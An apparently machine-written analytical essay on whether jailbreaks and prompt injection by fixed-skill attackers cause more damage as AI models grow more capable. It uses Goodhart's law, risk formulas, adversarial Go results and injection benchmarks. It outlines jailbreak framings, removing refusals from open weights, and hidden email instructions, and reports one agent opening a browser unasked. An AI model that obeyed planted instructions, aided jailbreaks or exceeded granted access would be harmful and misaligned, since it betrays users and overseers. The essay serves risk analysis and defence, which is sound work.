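# Whether fixed-skill human attackers cause more damage as exploited models grow more capable

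## Background: proxies, jailbreaks and the two capabilities involved

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to stop those models from helping with crimes, and some people try to get the help anyway. Suppose one such person finds a wording that gets past the refusals of a weak model several years old, then uses the same wording successfully on a much stronger model. The person's skill hasn't changed, but the responses differ. If the request was for help breaking into a company's network, the weak model might return a page of general advice, some of it wrong, while the strong one might write a working program and fix it when it fails.

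The second success may do more harm than the first, and the same words may do more harm again with next year's model, but that conclusion depends on several steps, any of which could fail. The person in the example is a fixed-skill attacker, meaning someone whose own knowledge and ability to break into or misuse models stay constant while the models change. The exploited model is the one the attacker breaks, misdirects or gets help from.

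### Safeguards and ways around them

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or plans on request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are part of the model. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding the answers that human raters approve of. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters screen users' requests and the model's answers, and the company may monitor accounts for signs of misuse. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several and hope that one catches what another misses.

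A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks rely only on wording. For example, the attacker might present the request as part of a story or split it into pieces that each look innocent. The attacker types these prompts into the same text box as everyone else and doesn't need to break into the company's computers.

Some models are much easier to misuse because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, run it on a private machine and retrain it until it stops refusing requests, with no company watching. The developer cannot take the model back. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. A company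 that keeps its weights private can at least fix a vulnerability for all its users at once.

The other distinction is between a model that advises and a model that acts. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. It might browse the web, edit files, run code or hand parts of the task to other agents. If a model only gives advice on how to commit a fraud, somebody still has to commit it. An agent can do some of that work too, if its tools allow, so developers sometimes confine agents to a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no access to the outside world.

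### Goodhart's law

A safeguard has to distinguish harmful help from harmless help, but nobody can measure harmfulness directly, so developers rely on a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Economists have long worried about proxies. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

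*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator, meaning anyone trying to steer a system, who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M. The regulator therefore picks a threshold c and allows only states of the world where M is at least c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection destroys the relationship between M and G that made M worth using. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen, expanding a list that Garrabrant drew up in 2017.

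In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, hard selection leads to conditions where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read too low in a gale stronger than it was designed for. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal, like a teacher who raises test marks without teaching the students anything.

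In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims knows which metric the regulator uses and exploits the gap between that metric and the goal. In a familiar story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding them. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a better documented case. Some electricity markets set prices by a known mathematical procedure, and an owner of power plants or lines who understands it can time maintenance to move prices in the owner's favour, as Enron legally did. Unlike noise or extreme conditions, an adversary searches for the places where the metric is wrong and can exploit them repeatedly.

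### A jailbreak as an adversarial failure

Developers want a model that helps when help does no harm and refuses otherwise. But whether help does harm depends on who is asking and what that person does next, and neither is in the text of the request. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weak points of national plans for responding to biological threats. A public health student and someone planning an attack could send the same message.

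So the developer uses something measurable instead. Refusal training relies on human raters' approval, which Bengio and colleagues call "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", and a filter relies on a score for how harmful text looks. In the notation above, G is harmlessness, M is the approval or the score, and the system returns any answer that clears the threshold.

In ordinary use this works fairly well, since people who want something forbidden often just ask for it. Jailbreakers deliberately disguise their requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", in which the harmful intent stays the same but changes to the surface of the prompt stop the model from refusing. The researchers therefore train the model to respond to the disguised request with the refusal it already gives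 to the plain one.

Training of this kind needs examples of the attacks it is meant to stop. It brings the proxy closer to the goal for attacks that have already been seen and may do less elsewhere, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe a game of cat and mouse, with developers patching and adversaries searching for gaps. A jailbreak is a case of adversarial Goodhart because the attacker knows the safeguard is there and shapes the request to get past it, whereas an honest user may find a gap between proxy and goal by accident.

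The description fits open-weight models less well, because someone who retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals removes the proxy instead of fooling it. The result is much the same for the fixed-skill attacker, who can in either case use the model's abilities for a purpose its developer meant to rule out.

### Whose capability sets the size of the loss

Discussions of adversarial Goodhart usually tie the loss to the adversary's power. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for example, researchers trained language models to score well on a proxy and tracked how far the proxy diverged from a better measure of quality. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because "the models involved are not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and they warned that their results might stop holding once models were powerful enough. Manheim likewise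 expects simple agents to lose to agents with more accurate models of their opponents.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result, with no adversary, about an agent that maximises a proxy for what people want. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities enough keeps the loss bounded, however, and for any amount of information some proxy then exists that leaves people better off than they are now. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

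These arguments are sound for the cases they describe, but the two studies of proxy optimisation involve only one capability. The same model would exploit the proxy and do the damage, so a limit on its capability limits both. A human jailbreaking a model involves two capabilities. The attacker's capability is what the person can do unaided, including getting past safeguards and using the model's output. The exploited model's capability is what it can do once it is helping. A person with little capability of their own may, after one successful jailbreak, have a great deal of the model's to draw on.

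Manheim and Garrabrant's own mathematics contains a hint of this. In their simplest adversarial model, the regulator's metric is its goal plus a stray quantity X, and the agent's metric is the agent's goal multiplied by X:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

If X averages zero, the agent's metric is useless to the agent over all possible states, because a high G_A raises M_A when X is positive and lowers it when X is negative. But the regulator keeps only states where M_R is high, and X tends to be high in those states too. In the states it keeps, M_A therefore tracks what the agent wants. Manheim and Garrabrant write that "even weak selection" by the agent is enough to hijack the regulator's selection. Manheim later calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic", since it has no value without the victim's actions.

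The equations also show that stricter selection by the regulator can strengthen the link between the agent's metric and the agent's goal. Suppose that G_R, G_A and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The correlation between the agent's metric and its goal is zero across all states, but rises to about 0.56 if the regulator keeps the better half of them and to about 0.93 if it keeps only the top hundredth. The agent's skill is the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from the regulator, the party being exploited. This is a toy model, and a regulator's strictness is not the same as a language model's skill, but it shows that a loss of this type can grow without the adversary becoming more skilled.

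Computer security has a more concrete version. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive some of its output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. How much the customer could destroy depended on the compiler's permissions and very little on the customer's skill.

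*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the idea to language models. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a job applicant's CV. Current models have no firm boundary between instructions they should follow and text they should only process, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. If such a model can operate tools, the system's owner should assume that an attacker could do as much harm through the model as with direct access to those tools.

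A jailbroken chatbot only partly resembles Hardy's compiler. The compiler let its user exploit its authority, which takes effect immediately whoever the user is. A chatbot provides knowledge and skill as advice, which a person may misread or be unable to carry out. An agent is closer to the compiler because it can act directly with whatever access it has.

All this matters most to anyone who expects losses to stay bounded because human attackers are limited. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) why that expectation has been reasonable. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, the risk from lone individuals stays fairly small. Those people may also be less likely to have the motive, since someone with a doctorate in molecular biology tends to have a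 promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that powerful models will break this pattern, because renting one "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

Some human limits would remain even then. Amodei grants that many violent people may lack the patience for a project of several months, however good the guidance. He thinks the best objection to the worry is the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors will bother to do. But patience and motive are different limits from skill, and lack of skill was supposed to cap the loss. If expected damage is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, an attacker's lack of skill lowers the chance of success. It limits the damage per success only to the extent that the attacker must still supply some of the skill personally.

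## The claim stated exactly: expected damage and its premises

As a formula, expected damage is

E = N × P × V

N is the number of attempts in some period, such as a year. P is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and V is the average damage when one does. The average includes people who get help but cause no damage. If nine in ten people who get help give up or fail, and the tenth causes a loss of $1 million, V is $100,000.

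Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give the closest published formula. They imagine a developer who has to show that a model's safeguards keep the danger from novices low. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage per successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after spending time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend. The integral gives the average chance of success, so this too is attempts times chance times damage.

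"Success" means different things in the two formulas, however. For Clymer and colleagues, an attempt succeeds only if it ends in the harm itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) likewise multiplies how often attackers start, how likely the whole chain of events is to run to its end, and how much harm results. In E = N × P × V, an attempt succeeds once it gets past the safeguard. Both definitions give the same total for harm done with the model's help, but the second separates the attacker's exploitation of the model from the help the model then provides.

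Published test results often don't make that distinction clearly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) criticises the usual measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a compliant answer. This rate can hide how fully the model complied, how severe the output was and how much effort the attack took. The paper recommends judging severity separately from compliance, which in effect separates V from P.

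### When expected damage grows with the model

Suppose that a stronger model replaces a weaker one and the number of attempts stays the same. Let P₁ and V₁ be the values for the weaker model and P₂ and V₂ those for the stronger. Expected damage rises exactly when P₂V₂ is greater than P₁V₁, or

V₂ / V₁ > P₁ / P₂

In other words, the damage per success has to grow by a larger factor than the chance of success shrinks.

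In an invented case, better safeguards cut the chance of success from 40% to 10%. If each success on the old model does 1 unit of damage, each attempt had an expected damage of 0.40. If a success on the new model is three times as damaging, expected damage falls to 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. If it is ten times as damaging, expected damage rises to 1.0. The break-even point is a factor of four. Percentages can mislead here, because it takes a 300% rise in V to offset a 75% fall in P.

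If capability m increases smoothly, the condition becomes

d(ln V)/dm > −d(ln P)/dm

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a fall in one factor can be compared directly with a rise in another. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to break down the change in risk for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by highly capable institutions. Their four factors are the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases. No single factor drove the increase in every case, and in some cases one factor fell while the total rose.

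These numbers are uncertain because nine human experts gave estimates for only one kind of attack, and a language model playing the part of experts supplied the rest. The team calls the results illustrative. It also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates apply only once safeguards have failed and do not measure how quickly P might fall.

A toy model in the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* puts the two sides together. The chance that a given jailbreak still works halves every h months, while the value of using it grows by one unit every τ months as models improve. After t months the expected value of an attempt is

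2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

Value here means value to the attacker, which is only a rough stand-in for damage. With a half-life of twelve months and one unit of value added every four months, the product doubles in the first year. After four years it is about 0.8, down from 1 at the start, because repeated halving eventually outweighs steady addition. If the value doubled every four months instead, the product would grow without limit. The essay's author admits that the true growth could be slower or faster than the model assumes. A result for the next model or two may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

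### Whether the model's ability adds to the attacker's or replaces it

How V grows depends on how the attacker's skill, s, combines with the model's capability, m. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian describes three main ways that people's efforts can combine, using the example of builders working on a city's defences. If the city has one wall and an enemy will attack its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest builder. If it has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best builder. In the third case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort.

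Let s be the attacker's skill and m the model's capability. The weakest-link rule sets damage at V = min(s, m), which makes skill and capability complements, because each is of little use without the other. The best-shot rule sets damage at V = max(s, m), which makes them substitutes, because either is enough on its own. Suppose s stays at 2 while m rises from 1 to 2, 5 and then 10. Damage is 1, 2, 2 and 2 under the weakest-link rule, and 2, 2, 5 and 10 under the best-shot rule. Once m exceeds s, further increases in m raise damage only under the best-shot rule.

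The skill in the weakest-link formula has to mean skill at the part of the work the model cannot do. Otherwise the formula would imply that no model helps anyone do more than they could alone.

A novice following a recipe is close to the weakest-link case, because better instructions stop helping once the mistakes come from the cooking rather than the recipe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of how AI might contribute to biological attacks, describes lone actors similarly. They mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their expertise and the physical work still limit them. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment.

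Now suppose the novice gives an order to an agent, which plans the work, writes the code, notices what failed and tries again. The novice's knowledge of programming hardly matters, so the best-shot rule fits better, and a better agent means a larger V. But some skill may still be necessary, because someone has to choose a target, give the agent access to the right tools and judge whether the result is any good. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, Anthropic gives a lower score to a jailbreak that yields many outputs of which only some work, because "the attacker still has to supply the expert judgment" needed to pick out the ones that work.

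Most real tasks mix the two rules. If a task has several necessary steps, and whichever of the two is better does each step, then

V = min over all steps i of max(sᵢ, mᵢ)

A fraud might have three steps: planning, writing software and collecting the money. Suppose the attacker's skills at these are 2, 1 and 3, and the model's are 5, 5 and 0 because it has no way to collect money. The higher scores at each step are 5, 5 and 3, and the lowest of these sets V at 3. If the model becomes twice as good at planning and programming, V stays at 3. If it can then also collect the money at level 10, V rises to 10. Damage may therefore stay flat through several generations of models and then jump when one of them removes the last obstacle. In the cyberattack estimates by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts often reasoned this way, citing narrow bottlenecks that limit attackers until AI can get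 past them.

Research on people working with AI suggests that neither pure rule is right on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis, pooled 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone. The best-shot rule would therefore overstate what a typical user gets. Results varied widely across tasks, and the studies are about collaboration in general, not crime.

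*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) helps explain how both rules can hold at once. People's performance improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average when they worked with AI. The AI substituted for their skill at solving problems alone but complemented a separate skill, working with AI, and the two skills were only moderately correlated. In the formula above, directing the model is an additional step that the attacker has to perform. A person may therefore gain a great deal from a model without knowing anything about the subject, but may gain little, however good the model becomes, if they direct it badly.

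### The argument that weak attackers mean bounded losses

The argument for expecting losses to stay bounded is that exploiting a safeguard takes skill. Models get better at recognising disguised requests, and developers get better at building filters, but a fixed-skill attacker doesn't improve. Such attackers should therefore succeed less and less often, and their lack of skill should limit the harm they do.

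Work on Goodhart's law gives this some support. *Embedded Agency* lists the adversarial form last of the law's four forms, as the one that tends to appear only when someone is optimising very hard. The best recent evidence is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025), which fits a curve to predict attack success rate from the capability gap, meaning the attacker's measured ability minus the exploited model's. It suggests that attackers of fixed capability, including humans, "may become ineffective against future models".

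All of this concerns P. Concluding from it that losses are bounded depends on two meanings of "weak". An attacker may be weak at getting past safeguards, or may have little power to do harm once past them. An attacker can be weak in one sense but not the other when the power comes from the exploited system, as in Hardy's story of the compiler.

A low chance of success also doesn't cap expected damage by itself. If P settles at 10%, or even 1%, and V keeps growing, E keeps growing too. The bounded-loss argument needs an extra assumption. It would be enough for P to keep falling at least as fast as V rises, or for the weakest-link rule to apply, in which case the attacker's lack of skill limits V directly and more capable models add nothing beyond that limit. Both assumptions are plausible for some attacks, but neither follows from the attacker's weakness at breaking in.

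One defence of the argument is that P will fall fast enough because the models that can do the most damage will also be the hardest to jailbreak. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI asks whether the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to relatively simple jailbreaks, and considers the answer far from obvious. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes resistance to developers' investment in safeguards and finds that resistance correlates only weakly with general capability. If so, a more capable model may be harder to jailbreak or no harder, depending on what its developer does.

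Anthropic's draft scale scores the two kinds of ability separately. One score measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, judged by expertise in cybersecurity. The other measures how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into a working attack, judged by expertise in using language models. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The bounded-loss argument leaves out jailbreaks that produce expert-level work and that a beginner can operate.

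### The four premises of the opposing claim

The opposing claim is that damage from fixed-skill attackers grows as models improve. It rests on four premises:

1. **Access stays possible.** An attacker of unchanged skill can still get past the safeguards of newer models often enough to matter.
2. **Ability is retained.** A model still has much of its normal ability when someone uses it through a jailbreak.
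3. **The attacker can use it.** A person without much skill can direct the model and act on what it produces.
4. **Help becomes damage.** Better help leads to more harm in the world, despite defences and whatever practical obstacles remain.

The access premise concerns P, and the other three concern V. They can be written as shares of the model's capability. Let r be the share that survives the jailbreak, u the share of that which the attacker can use, and d the damage that each usable unit causes. Then V = m × r × u × d, and the growth in V from one model to the next is

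V₂/V₁ = (m₂/m₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (u₂/u₁) × (d₂/d₁)

Losing a constant share of a model's ability doesn't change the proportional growth in V. If a jailbreak always removes half of a model's ability, a tenfold increase in capability still gives a tenfold increase in V. Growth stops only if the share the attacker can use shrinks as models improve. This happens under the weakest-link rule. For example, if the attacker can use half of the old model's ability but only a twentieth of the new one's, V stays the same despite the tenfold increase in capability. Evidence that jailbroken models perform badly, or that novices waste much of their advice, counts against a high level of damage now, but it counts against growth only if the problem gets worse as models improve.

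Risk models sometimes include one of these premises. Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if safeguards suddenly failed, and assume that the model would then behave exactly like a version with no safeguards, so r equals 1. That assumption is sensible for a cautious developer, but it cannot show how much ability a real jailbreak leaves intact.

### Four claims about damage that can come apart

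"Jailbreaks are becoming more dangerous" could mean that damage per success is rising or that expected damage is rising. It could also mean a rise in marginal damage, the damage beyond what the same attackers could have done without the jailbroken model, or in worst-case damage, the largest loss a single success could cause.

The damage from each successful attack and the expected damage can move in opposite directions. In the invented example where V tripled, each success did more damage, but expected damage fell by a quarter. A headline about a record loss and a report of falling yearly losses could therefore both be accurate.

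Expected damage can also rise while the size of each disaster stays the same. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, before and after AI becomes able to help many more people with the necessary skills and planning. The yearly chance rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures rise because more people could and would carry out an attack, while estimated deaths if an epidemic takes off stay at 2.5 million. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the estimate assumes that nobody takes further measures to reduce the risk. The median estimate among eleven outside reviewers was 8,000.

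Marginal damage depends on what else the attacker could use. Clymer and colleagues define a model's uplift as the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it, so uplift can fall as the alternatives improve, even if the model never changes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, a jailbroken model that found it would have given attackers something new. The same discovery today scores zero on Anthropic's scale, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

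People use "worst case" for both P and V. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, it means that a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any request, suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit because novices need time to use the help. This worst case concerns access and does not establish how large a single loss could be.

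Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to defining risk as probability times consequence because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. For example, a 40% chance of losing 1 unit and a 0.04% chance of losing 1,000 both have an expected damage of 0.40, but a company could absorb the smaller loss, while the larger one might bankrupt it. They prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The far end of the curve is the maximum possible damage.

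## Making a model fail, misdirecting it and getting its help

The formulas above assume that the attacker wants the model's help. An attacker may instead want only to make a model fail at its job, so that whoever relies on it loses, or to make another person's agent carry out an order that its user never gave. A weak attacker can sometimes achieve any of these three aims against a strong model. But the damage grows with something different in each case, so a striking result about one may be weak evidence about the others.

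### Making a model fail

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. This adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the weights. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a setting well above the level of the best human players.

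The adversary was still weak at Go. A co-author who was a novice beat it, and it ranked at roughly a novice's level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A human can easily see and avoid this trap. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

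People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the paper describes as a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot on the same server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs. The result shows that an attacker can be far weaker than the victim, though the attack still takes some knowledge of Go.

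KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where such a trap was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers beat all of them. KataGo's developers had by then more than doubled the special training, yet one new attacker won 91% of games with a trick that didn't involve rings. The researchers also let an attacker and a defender train against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Attackers generally won less often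 when the program searched further ahead before each move, so extra computing power gave some protection.

KataGo lost only games of Go. Wang and colleagues point out that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be dire. The damage there would depend on what people had staked on the system. If a trading program can lose at most $1 million under limits set by its owner, an attacker who makes it fail can cost the owner up to $1 million, however capable the program is. Making KataGo fail also doesn't give the attacker its skill at Go, since the adversary that beats it still loses to novices.

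Capability is indirectly linked to damage, because people tend to rely more on systems that usually work well. For example, the owner of a better trading program may give it a limit of $10 million, but can also choose a different limit.

### Misdirecting an agent

Hardy's story of the compiler that overwrote a billing file describes a different kind of attack, in which the victim works properly but for the wrong person. The compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when they later gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory.

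The compiler "serves two masters", in Hardy's words. It had the customer's authority to write one file and the company's authority to write another, and no way to keep the two authorities separate. Checking for forbidden file names didn't solve the problem, because there were many sensitive files and new ones kept appearing. Hardy's remedy was to make customers hand over the right to write to a file together with the file itself. A customer without the right to write to the billing file would then have no such right to hand over.

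Prompt injection exploits an AI agent in the same way. Anthropic gives an example in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent may obey those instructions as if the user had written them. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is and can send the same email to a thousand people. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a real flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which let attackers steal data without any action by the user.

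The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can read email but cannot send anything out, an order to forward messages achieves nothing. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Instructions hidden in the output of the agents' tools succeeded in 43% of attempts. Giving each agent only the tools its role required stopped every attack that relied on using another agent's privileges, although the models were no better at spotting hidden instructions.

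The agent's own user often bears the loss. In tests of agents doing legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that planted text could make agents send confidential messages to the wrong recipient in up to 88% of cases. In its essay *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep expects AI agents to multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends Hardy's remedy for them.

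### Whether newer models resist hidden instructions better

Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models to find their weaknesses, ran a large public competition to test this. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

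Several tests compare an older model with its successor. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the original models and on newer ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports July 2026 results on a benchmark Gray Swan built from such attacks, and Anthropic's September report covers a larger version. Anthropic also describes an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against older Claude models and then ran unchanged on newer ones, with 200 tries at each of 40 coding tasks. The tests differ too much to compare rows of this table with each other.

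| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, rerun attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, legal work | GPT-5.2: 66.2% | GPT-5.4: 58.1% |
| The Decoder, success within 15 tries | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Anthropic, larger benchmark, success within 15 tries | Claude Fable 5: 6.5% | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
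| Anthropic, automated attacks on coding agents | Claude Fable 5: 9.70% | Claude Fable 5.1: 9.26% |

The newer model did better every time, but the comparison may overstate some of its gains. The rerun attacks included many that people had tailored to Gemini 2.5 Pro but none tailored to Gemini 3 Pro. Benchmark scores also become outdated. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

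The last row bears most directly on fixed-skill attackers, because the attacking program stayed the same while the models changed. It shows almost no improvement in resistance. The same program succeeded in only 0.3% of its tries against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than either Fable. The comparison is imperfect because Fable sends some requests flagged by its filters to an older model, and that model's failures count in Fable's results. Still, it doesn't support the idea that more capable models automatically resist better.

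Other results point the same way. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance. The company that trained the model seemed to matter more. In the tests of legal work, attacks succeeded about half as often on one open-weight model as on GPT-5.2. The open-weight model had weaker safety training, but it couldn't keep track of enough text and missed planted instructions that a model better at reading long documents would have found. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 33.8% against the much older GPT-4o-mini.

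Success also depends on where the attacker plants the instructions. *LivePI* (2026) found that instructions in a group chat worked on every model tested, while those in local documents worked between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. Training on known attacks can also protect models less than expected, much as it did in Go. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

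Even so, some models now resist nearly all of these attacks in tests. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of instructions hidden in outside material, compared with 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. The security company PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has reason to stress the remaining danger, but its claim also implies that there were no successful attacks on the model in other tests.

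### Whether agents get wider access

There is less evidence about access, and most of it describes a single point in time. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes companies giving agents access to email, code and internal documents, and letting them act on their own. It reports on a review of 100 agents in commercial use, of which only 11% could withstand a single hostile document. Agents that write code or operate a computer were the most exposed. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) recounts how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

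A stronger model may also find uses for permissions that a weaker one would have left unused, so an agent's real access can grow without anyone granting it more. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked a coding agent running Claude Fable to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left the room. A few minutes later the agent was opening a browser window and going to the page. Willison had not told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it couldn't control the mouse or keyboard. Nobody was attacking this agent, but an attacker who had planted an instruction could have used the same access.

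Wider use of agents can offset their better resistance to misdirection, because an attacker can send another copy of a message at almost no cost. If a message misdirects one in a thousand agents that read it, sending it to 10,000 agents misdirects about ten. If resistance improves tenfold but ten times as many agents read the message, it still misdirects about ten, and expected damage rises if each agent has access to more than before. These numbers are invented, and a benchmark score shouldn't be taken as the success rate of ordinary spam.

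### Getting the model's help

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The model may have no access to a third party's files, and it only has to fail to refuse. The attacker wants good work from it, such as a convincing fraud or a program that runs, so a more capable model can be more useful to the attacker even if it has the same tools and nobody else relies on it.

Anthropic's September report gives an idea of what its models could do if they didn't refuse. Anthropic took versions of its models with reduced harmlessness training and tested them in two simulated political influence campaigns, where the model had to keep going despite account bans and other obstacles. On the campaign to discourage voting, the median score out of 32 was 18.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, 24.0 for Claude Mythos 5 and 29.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1, the newest of the three. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable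 5.1, which resisted hidden instructions so well on the benchmark. A model can evidently get better at resisting other people's instructions while also becoming more capable of helping a user who gets past its refusals.

These scores show that the model's own capability, the quantity m in the formula for damage per success, rose between releases. They do not show how much help an attacker would get from a jailbroken model, because the ordinary versions of the models refused both tasks, the targets were simulated people, and a jailbroken model may perform worse than one that never learned to refuse.

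### A coding agent turned against its owner

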